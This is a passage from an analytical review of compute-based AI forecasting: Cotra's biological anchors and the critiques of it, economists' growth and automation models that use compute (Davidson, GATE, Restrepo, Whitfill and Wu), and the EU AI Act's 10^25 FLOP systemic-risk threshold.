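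She then adjusted all her estimates to account for the fact that no company had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If ten or a hundred times as much compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some rich company would already have built it. She ruled out any requirement below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10^28.

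The other extreme is the compute of every nervous system in the history of animal life. Nerve cells appeared around 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds, ago. Cotra assumed that the typical animal since then resembled a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. She also assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would perform 10^25 FLOP/s, somewhat more than all the human brains alive in 2020, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

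The evolution anchor is 17 powers of ten larger than the lifetime anchor. Ten of these come from the rate of computation, which is 10^25 FLOP/s across all animals and 10^15 FLOP/s in one brain. The other seven come from the time, which is 10^16 seconds for evolution and 10^9 seconds for a lifetime.

The estimate depends on how much of the process that produced human intelligence a developer has to repeat. A child learns with a brain that evolution has already shaped for learning. If engineers have learning methods about as good as a newborn's, they need only enough compute to match a lifetime of learning. If they have to find those methods by trial and error, they may also need compute for some of the search that evolution carried out. Compute in Cotra's report is thus a proxy for how hard it is to produce a mind by learning or by search, whereas an engineer budgets compute to reduce loss.

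Evolution was probably a wasteful search. Population sizes depended on the food supply, and an animal with a slightly better brain could still die by accident. AlphaStar's entire training run used less compute than Cotra's estimate for one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first jellyfish. For these reasons, Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough, even with 2020 methods.

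### Training a network the size of a brain

Cotra put most weight on three anchors between these extremes. They combine the brain's speed with the scaling laws that engineers had fitted to language models:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per second of experience. Cotra set it at around 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she assumed that engineers' designs are less efficient than nature's. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience the model needs before the training software can score its performance. D is the number of these stretches of experience, or data points. It grows with the number of parameters, P, and Cotra's working formula was D = 1,700 × P^0.8. She expected a model with this F to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

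Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty was the horizon length. A language model gets feedback after every token, or about a second of reading, whereas it might take months to judge how well someone is running a company or a research programme. Cotra thought that transformative AI would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had refined this ability in animals whose generations lasted months or years. Training a model directly for this ability might require feedback over similarly long periods.

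With a horizon of one year, or 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, each data point takes about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as all of GPT-3's training. The formula gives 6.5 × 10^14 data points, so the total is about 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra's median for the long horizon is close, at 10^38 FLOP, but doesn't match exactly because she worked with whole probability distributions. Her median for a horizon of about half a minute is 10^31 FLOP.

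The genome anchor is an attempt to reduce the training compute that a long horizon requires. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, far less than the brain's synapses could store. If developers needed only that many parameters to describe a brain-like learner, they would need far fewer data points. Cotra doubted that so few parameters would be enough. She estimated that an ordinary network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size could learn to master new video games within an hour of play after about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, and a network with that many parameters would have cost less than $3 million to train. Researchers had tried to build such quick learners without success, which counted against the genome anchor's lower estimate.

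| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

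The weights are Cotra's personal probabilities, and she said that other people's might reasonably differ. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* presents an early review in which David Roodman objected mainly to combining the anchors this way. If the anchors are rival theories and at most one is right, a weighted mixture makes sense, and the result should be as wide as the disagreement among them. But if they are rough measurements of the same quantity, a statistician would combine them into an estimate narrower than any of them.

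### From a requirement to a date

No developer could have met most of these requirements in 2020. At that year's prices, a training run of 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual output. Cotra expected the gap to close because chips would get cheaper, companies would spend more, and algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed.

In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute list the assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, and that the compute needed to train transformative AI halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She also assumes that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest economy's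 GDP.

A simplified version of the calculation for the medium horizon shows how these work together. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the 3 × 10^34 FLOP needed would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars in 2020. By 2047, the price of compute halves almost eleven times, and the amount needed halves nine times, once every three years. Together these reduce the cost by a factor of about 900,000, to $330 billion. The budget for the largest run grows to about $450 billion by then, and first covers the cost in 2046 or 2047.

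Cotra did this for every anchor and weighted the results. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model gives a 10 per cent chance that somebody could afford the training run by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Building the system might take longer. After considering other evidence, Cotra put her own median for transformative AI at about 2050, with a 15 per cent chance by 2036.

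Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 to 35 per cent. Her main reason was that she now thought a system able to do most AI research would be enough, because it would quickly help to build the rest. She had previously pictured a system able to do almost any job a remote worker does. The less capable system could be smaller, and it might manage without learning new skills as fast as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because newer chips were faster, big companies paid less for them, and engineers used them more fully than she had assumed. None of her reasons concerned the brain's speed.

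### Does the comparison carry any information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue that opens with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, and he thought compute was no better as a basis for comparison.

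He also doubted that anyone would build human-level AI by scaling up 2020 methods by a factor of trillions. He expected researchers to find a different approach first, and thought an estimate of the compute needed for the old approach couldn't be used to predict when. Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

The comparison with watts goes too far. Engineers have a law relating compute to loss that has held over many powers of ten, and they have no such law relating a computer's power supply to its error rate, so compute is at least the right kind of quantity. But the evidence on algorithmic progress partly supports Yudkowsky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that replacing one network design with another had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at the scale of 2023. If two designs that run on the same chips can differ that much, a comparison between a chip and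 a brain could be off by far more.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had attacked claims Cotra did not make. Most of the critique, he wrote, concerns how developers will build transformative AI, and the report explicitly makes no assumption about that. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out but still found the method useful. An anchor can limit the date of transformative AI without describing how developers will build it. If a crude search on the scale of evolution would work, and developers will be able to afford something close to it this century, then a cleverer method should arrive no later. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary for general readers on Cold Takes, makes the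 same point about the more extreme milestones, several of which he expected developers to reach before 2100.

Treating the comparison as an upper limit answers the claim that it carries no information, because an upper limit can hold even if brains and chips work in completely different ways. But the limit then depends on the anchors that require the most compute. Moravec's date would have failed as an upper limit, since computers passed his estimate of the brain's speed and human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky similarly suggested in the dialogue that people who don't know how to build AI could need more compute than the anchors allow for. Cotra's limit is safer than Moravec's because it includes the evolutionary search that produced brains, but it is very loose.

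An upper limit also doesn't justify a median. The 2050 date came from the weights assigned to the anchors and from the trends, and most of the anchors have little effect on it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, found that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changed the model's dates, because the anchors with lower and higher compute estimates roughly cancel out.

### The inputs that drove the result

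Critics who accepted the framework asked which of its numbers mattered most. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, since after enough decades of falling prices even a simulation of evolution becomes affordable. He also noted that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the model understated the uncertainty because it treated the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. His adjustments moved the median date for affordable compute to 2036.

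Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tested the trends in Cotra's model using predictions from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the superforecasters predicted several quantities close to Cotra's inputs. They expected the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years, and spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years from a base of $35 million in 2024. Using these forecasts with Cotra's original anchors moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090. The forecast for spending growth had the largest effect. By 2023 developers had spent more on a single run than the superforecasters predicted for 2024.

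So far, Cotra's date seems to have been wrong because she underestimated algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective from Astral Codex Ten, reports a 2025 review in which John Crox compared her inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of compute. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which added a little to the growth. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, and Epoch's figure was 200 per cent, a tripling. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold her forecast implied. Over five years, those rates compound to growth of about 140,000-fold and 600-fold respectively.

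Putting the tripling into the simplified calculation above, with everything else unchanged, moves the medium-horizon date from 2046 or 2047 to around 2033. Crox did the calculation properly, using Epoch's figures in Davidson's later version of the model, and got 2030.

Cotra had warned readers about this input. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote. Her main source was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much compute it took to match a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she expected slower progress towards a vague, general goal than on a narrow benchmark. Alexander thinks the bias ran the other way, because matching AlexNet was an easy target on which researchers had already made most of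 the easy gains, and there was more room for improvement at the frontier. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the measured gain depends on the scale of the training run.

Cotra's 2022 revision did not correct the mistake. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she had made about five changes to her model that year, none of them a straightforward increase in the rate of algorithmic progress. However, another reader had asked about this in the comments under her update, citing newer evidence that efficiency doubled every year.

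Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad parameter made its date wrong. This is too generous in one respect, because he and Crox checked the trends, which anyone can measure, but nobody has yet been able to check the anchors. A date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but their expectation isn't evidence that 3 × 10^34 FLOP is the right requirement. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 has an effective compute of about 7 × 10^28 FLOP. This is above the lifetime anchor's median and less than a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's median. At the recent rate of growth, effective compute will reach the medium-horizon figure in 2031 or 2032. If transformative AI arrives well before then, Cotra overestimated the requirement as well as underestimating the rate of progress.

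Alexander also treats the short horizon as refuted, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the economy. His evidence comes from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time. But METR's time horizon describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length, H, is how long a model has to act in training before it gets feedback. Developers trained today's models largely on next-token prediction, with a horizon of about a second, yet Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that these models can now do tasks that take people hours, approaching a full day. If anything, this supports the view that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks, which would make the anchors that require less compute more plausible. However, some of that ability may come from reinforcement learning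 on longer problems, where feedback is delayed.

### An estimate without the brain

One alternative estimates the compute requirement from loss alone. Epoch called it the Direct Approach, and *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a survey of forecasting methods, discusses it alongside Cotra's report. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who published it in 2023, asked how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. For a perfect judge, the amount can be calculated from the avoidable part of the loss, which measures how much evidence each token provides. With Besiroglu's corrected constants, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has an avoidable loss of about 0.09 per token. A perfect judge who started at even odds would need roughly 23 tokens to be 90 per cent sure, and a human reader would need many more. If a judge can't tell the difference over the length of a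 scientific paper, the model can presumably do the work of writing one. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the compute needed for this as an upper limit, since a model might do useful research long before its prose was indistinguishable from a scientist's. Their method doesn't compare models with brains, but it extrapolates the scaling law far beyond any model that engineers have trained and assumes that imitating the text of research amounts to doing research.

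### How engineers' findings reached the forecast

Cotra's report depended on engineers' results, and at least one later result changed her estimate. She took the exponent of 0.8 in her formula for data points largely from the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan's team. When Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to parameters, she concluded that a brain-sized model would need more data than she had thought. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 6 × 10^15 data points for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about nine times as many as her formula gives.

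For engineers, the same discovery was good news. A commenter under Cotra's update asked how a more efficient recipe could push the date back. Other readers answered that it depends on what one holds fixed. Engineers aim for a certain loss, and a better recipe reaches it with less compute. Cotra held the model's size fixed, based on the brain, so a recipe that called for more data per parameter increased the compute needed to train her model. The commenter replied that no estimate of brain size deserved that much trust. Both sides accepted the formula and the number of operations, but they disagreed about whether compute measured progress towards a level of performance or what it takes to train a brain-sized model.

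They could have this argument because Cotra had written down how she got from a count of operations to a forecast. She gave a formula, a distribution for each term and a weight for each anchor, and published the spreadsheet so that readers could change them. Hobbhahn, Hadshar and Crox all produced new dates by substituting their own inputs. Few other uses of training compute are as easy to check. But the link between a brain's operations and a machine's is still a judgement, and no experiment on language models can directly confirm a weight of 30 per cent for the medium horizon.

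Forecasters have since replaced the report's way of setting the compute requirement, which was the hardest part to test. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still predicts dates from the growth of effective compute, but its original model sets the requirement using METR's measurements of coding tasks. Its target, the "Automated Coder", is also narrower than Cotra's. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

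## Compute in economists' models of growth and automation

Cotra's forecast stopped at the year when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. Economists want to know what happens to output and wages while AI takes over work, and how long that takes. They usually describe an economy with a production function, a formula that gives total output from inputs such as labour, machines and buildings. Since 2023, several models have included compute among those inputs.

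### From a training run to economic growth

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built directly on Cotra's report. He asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, which he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, and counted a task as readily automatable only if firms could profitably reorganise their work around the AI within a year.

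Davidson took the training requirement from the anchors. His central estimate was that AGI would need 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he guessed that AI able to do 20 per cent of tasks would need 10^32. He had only weak evidence for this gap of four powers of ten. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more increases of that size might close the gap, which would make it five powers of ten. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggested a gap of about two. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

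The speed at which developers cross the gap depends on the growth of effective compute:

effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In Davidson's model, a larger training run lets AI do more tasks, which raises output, and part of that output pays for bigger runs. It also speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so each dollar buys more effective compute for the next run. This feedback cuts the time AI takes to go from doing 20 per cent of tasks to 100 per cent from about 12 years, with human investment alone, to about five. Davidson then ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The median was three years, with a tenth of the results under ten months and a tenth over 12 years.

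Davidson's model put the median date for AGI at 2043, ten years earlier than the date he got from Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. He used Cotra's anchors and also her assumption that software efficiency doubles only every 2.5 years, which was the input that did most to make her date too late. He noted that most measurements in particular fields gave a doubling time of one to two years, and estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI two to five years closer.

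### Why some tasks hold back the rest

An economy needs many kinds of work at once, so a shortage of one kind limits the value of the others. Economists measure the strength of this effect with the elasticity of substitution (σ). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more compute per worker, σ is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes when σ is above 1, because plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, in which case the scarcer one becomes a bottleneck.

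The table shows a simple economy in which compute and labour count equally. Labour stays fixed, output starts at 1, and only compute grows.

| Growth in compute | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of compute can more than double output.

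Davidson applied this idea to tasks, with σ at about two-thirds. If AI automates a share x of tasks, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x), because workers can move to the remaining tasks. If the supply of AI for the automated tasks is unlimited, the factor is 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. These models give such large increases in output near full automation because the upper limit rises steeply as x approaches 1.

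This formula leaves out physical capital, which Davidson's full model includes. He made what he called a wild guess that unlimited AGI, without any extra machines or buildings, would raise output about sixfold.

### Ranking work by the compute it takes

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use compute to rank tasks by difficulty. They divide jobs into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or recognising an expression on a student's face, and order them by the number of operations a machine needs to perform each one. Walking over uneven ground, which people find effortless, takes far more operations than adding up a column of figures.

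An automation index, I, marks the hardest task that machines can do. For a task of difficulty i, the amount of work done is

- capital + labour, if i is below I
- labour alone, if i is at or above I

The index rises exponentially, and the tasks combine into output with σ below 1.

Wages can rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks for people to do. But human tasks may have a maximum difficulty, because the brain has a finite computing capacity, for which Korinek and Suh cite Carlsmith's report. In that case, the index eventually passes that maximum and wages collapse.

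The collapse in wages can start before machines can do every task. In one of their illustrations, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, because workers are scarce and concentrate on what machines can't do. Wages then fall by about 85 per cent before automation reaches 91 per cent of tasks. From that point a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital, since either could do the next task.

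Korinek and Suh also simulated full automation within 20 years and within five, the range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. Growth was up to about ten times faster than in their business-as-usual scenario. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives the business-as-usual rate as about 2 per cent a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of work, but a long tail of hard tasks remains. Wages collapse, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

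The paper measures a task's difficulty by the compute needed to perform it, which is inference compute, but its evidence that the index grows exponentially includes a chart of the compute used to train leading AI systems. Training compute and inference compute grow at different rates. Under the Hoffmann team's rule, ten times as much training compute goes with a model about 3.2 times larger, which needs only about 3.2 times as many operations per token. The chart is therefore poor evidence for how fast the index will rise, though the paper's mathematical results are unaffected because they take the growth of the index as given.

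### Training compute and digital workers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, separates training compute from inference compute. Epoch built it partly to help economists and AI researchers debate automation, and put it on a website where anyone can change the assumptions.

In GATE, training compute determines which tasks AI can do. The automated share of tasks stays at its starting level until training compute reaches a threshold. It then rises by the same number of percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, up to 100 per cent. If the share started at 4 per cent and rose to 100 per cent between 10^32 and 10^36 FLOP, which are Davidson's figures, each tenfold increase would add 24 points.

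Inference compute determines how much of that work AI does:

digital workers on a task = compute available for the task ÷ compute one digital worker needs

A digital worker is the amount of AI that does as much of a task as one person. Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. In GATE's example, a model trained with 10^30 FLOP that can use up to 100 times as much inference compute matches one trained with 10^31 FLOP. Epoch limits this substitution to a few powers of ten. Some tasks are too hard for a small model however long it runs.

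Training is a fixed cost, since a company can copy a finished model as often as it likes, while inference is a recurring cost because every extra digital worker needs chips. GATE therefore calculates the best way to divide the world's compute between training and inference each year. It also divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other capital.

Epoch's default elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is about 0.6, which it derived from Knoblach and colleagues' 2019 estimates for the whole economy. At this value, if AI could do a third of all tasks in unlimited amounts and nobody changed jobs, the combined contribution of human and digital labour would rise only about 1.9-fold. Nobody knows whether an elasticity measured before modern AI still applies, so one of the model's most important inputs is an extrapolation.

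### Wages at the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies where an economy ends up once AGI exists and compute keeps growing. People or computers can do any kind of work:

work done = labour + compute ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo defines AGI as the point where α is finite for every kind of work, so that enough compute could replace human work of any kind.

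He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work such as crafts or hospitality, which doesn't. He proves that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Tasks may still be complements, but labour no longer holds back growth because compute can do every task. Output therefore grows at the same rate as compute in the long run.

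The formula also implies a maximum wage. An employer won't pay a worker more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job, so the wage can't exceed A × α for the most compute-intensive work the person can do.

An H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations per second, according to GATE. If the chip runs constantly for three years, each hour costs $1.14. This figure excludes electricity, buildings and idle time, which would raise it.

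| Compute needed to match the worker | Highest hourly wage |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | $1.14 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | $11 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | $114 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | $1,140 |

Suppose an accountant's bookkeeping takes 10^15 FLOP/s to replicate and her negotiations with clients take 10^17. She would leave the bookkeeping to machines and could earn up to $114 an hour for negotiating. If a better algorithm halved the compute needed to negotiate, the most she could earn would fall to $57 an hour.

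The first row uses Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, and the other three cover the range Restrepo cites, 10^16 to 10^18. The brain estimate alone therefore changes the wage limit by a factor of a thousand. In the model, A is what compute earns in its best use, but the example uses the current price of a chip instead. If compute became very profitable, its price and the wage limit would both rise.

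Restrepo shows that total wages would still be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least that much. He notes that this argument weakens if the zone has to compete with AI for land or energy.

This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers use different starting points. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh describe a fall from the high wages of a partly automated economy, and in their basic model wages are the same at full automation as with no automation. Workers could therefore lose most of their peak wages and still be no worse off than in a world without machines.

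### Experiments as a bottleneck in AI research

If AI could do AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. This process could lead to an "intelligence explosion", with no new chips required. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop it. In their model,

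improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is algorithm quality, not Restrepo's price of compute. K is research compute, L is human and AI research labour, and F combines K and L with an elasticity of σ. The exponent φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as algorithms improve, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, but a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion under that condition, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that φ + λ is above 1, and earlier studies suggest this is possible.

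To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute as the number of experiments close to the size of the company's best model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. Researchers may need experiments that large because a small one may not show whether a method will work in a very large model. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. With this measure σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero means that extra labour adds nothing without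 a matching increase in experiments.

The same records therefore suggest either that an explosion is possible or that there is a hard bottleneck, depending on whether the researchers count operations or large experiments. Engineering evidence doesn't settle which is right. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small experiments can mislead, while Meta's benchmark forecast for Llama suggests that they can be reliable.

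The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a report in the technology news outlet *The Information* that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of large experiments by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate depends only on changes in staff numbers, which include people who don't do research.

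### One training run and the world's chips

Scaling laws and biological anchors concern the compute used for a single training run. Restrepo's Q is the computing capacity of the whole economy, and GATE uses both quantities. They are easy to confuse because their units have similar names. Restrepo uses "flops" for operations per second, and a footnote in GATE defines FLOP the same way, but the model also uses FLOP for the total number of operations in a training run.

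The two quantities differ greatly in size. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips with the combined computing power of about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025. At peak speed, they could perform about 5 × 10^29 operations a year. In less than two hours, they could supply the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

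The five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of this capacity, according to Epoch, which estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, or 10 to 15 per cent of the running total. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI chips, but it rented many to cloud customers and used others for tasks such as recommending content. The largest training run is therefore a poor guide to how much AI labour the economy can run.

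Whether training compute or running compute limits automation depends on how much more compute training takes. In the default settings of Davidson's model, training an AGI takes about 10^13 times as much compute as running it for a working year, according to a comment under the LessWrong version of his summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. If training takes 10^36 FLOP, a working year takes 10^23. The compute used for training could then run ten trillion AI workers for a year, more than a thousand for every person on Earth. This is why Davidson found that running compute was rarely a bottleneck.

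The conclusion changes if training AGI takes only 10^28 FLOP, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, while running one AI worker for a year still takes 10^23. The compute for one training run would then support 100,000 AI workers for a year, and all the AI chips running at the end of 2025 would support about five million, compared with a world labour force of about 3.6 billion. The date of the first AGI training run would therefore be a poor guide to when AI replaces most workers, because the world would still have to build many more chips or find ways to run AI with less compute.

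A similar calculation shows how distant Restrepo's long run could be. If replacing each of 3.6 billion workers took 10^16 FLOP/s, the total would be more than 2,000 times the capacity of the AI chips running in 2025. Under his formula, labour's share of income can't exceed its share of all compute, human and machine. That share would currently be over 99.9 per cent, so the limit has no effect yet. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace it would match the human total in about seven years, or about 11 if replacing each worker took 10^18 FLOP/s.

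Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. Epoch considers a case in which two leading developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had already begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Davidson's feedback from output to training would then be needed even to maintain the trend.

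### An estimate without compute

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, has no compute variable. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 per cent of work, by value, and cut the cost of that work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. In Davidson's central case, by contrast, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in a few years.

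These forecasts differ mainly in how many tasks they assume AI can do. The idea of dividing work into tasks doesn't explain the gap, since Acemoglu and Restrepo developed much of the economics of task automation together. Acemoglu chose one share of tasks for the whole decade, based on evidence about the AI of the time. Davidson and GATE make the share rise with training compute, which has been growing several-fold a year. That allows for improvement that Acemoglu's method leaves out, but it requires a formula for how many tasks each increase in compute adds. Davidson and Epoch state their formulas openly, and neither formula is based on measurements of tasks that AI has taken over.

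In these models, training compute is a proxy for the range of human labour that AI can replace, and the economy's stock of compute is a proxy for an unusual kind of productive capital that can do the work of people.

Engineers' findings have changed the results of some of these models. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations. Crox later updated the model with newer measurements, which brought its forecast date forward. GATE bases its rate of software progress on published estimates, including 2024 estimates by Ho's team. Restrepo's theory depends much less on such evidence. He cites estimates of the brain's speed, but his propositions would be the same if those estimates were wrong by a factor of a million.

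He nevertheless specifies precisely how compute translates into work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining AGI in economic terms, which they say makes rigorous discussion possible. But he has no measured value of α for any real job.

Economists have also begun to separate uses of compute that a single total would combine. GATE separates training from inference, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, inference and training as three possible bottlenecks in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that "compute" most commonly refers to training and sometimes to experiments, but restricts its model to compute that does the work of human researchers. Better technology has two separate effects in that model. Each unit of compute does more research, and fewer research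 tasks require a person. The model can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop an intelligence explosion, and the paper leaves the division of compute among these uses to future research.

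## The EU AI Act: a presumption of systemic risk at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for training compute, and a company's duties depend on whether its AI model is above or below it. Changing the threshold takes a formal legal act, whereas an economist can revise a compute figure in an economic model as soon as better evidence arrives.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless the models have systemic risk. Training compute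 is the main test for whether a model belongs in this stricter class.

### How the presumption works

The Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

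Article 51, in the European Commission's current text, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legislators did not specify which benchmarks to use or what score would be high enough, but the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

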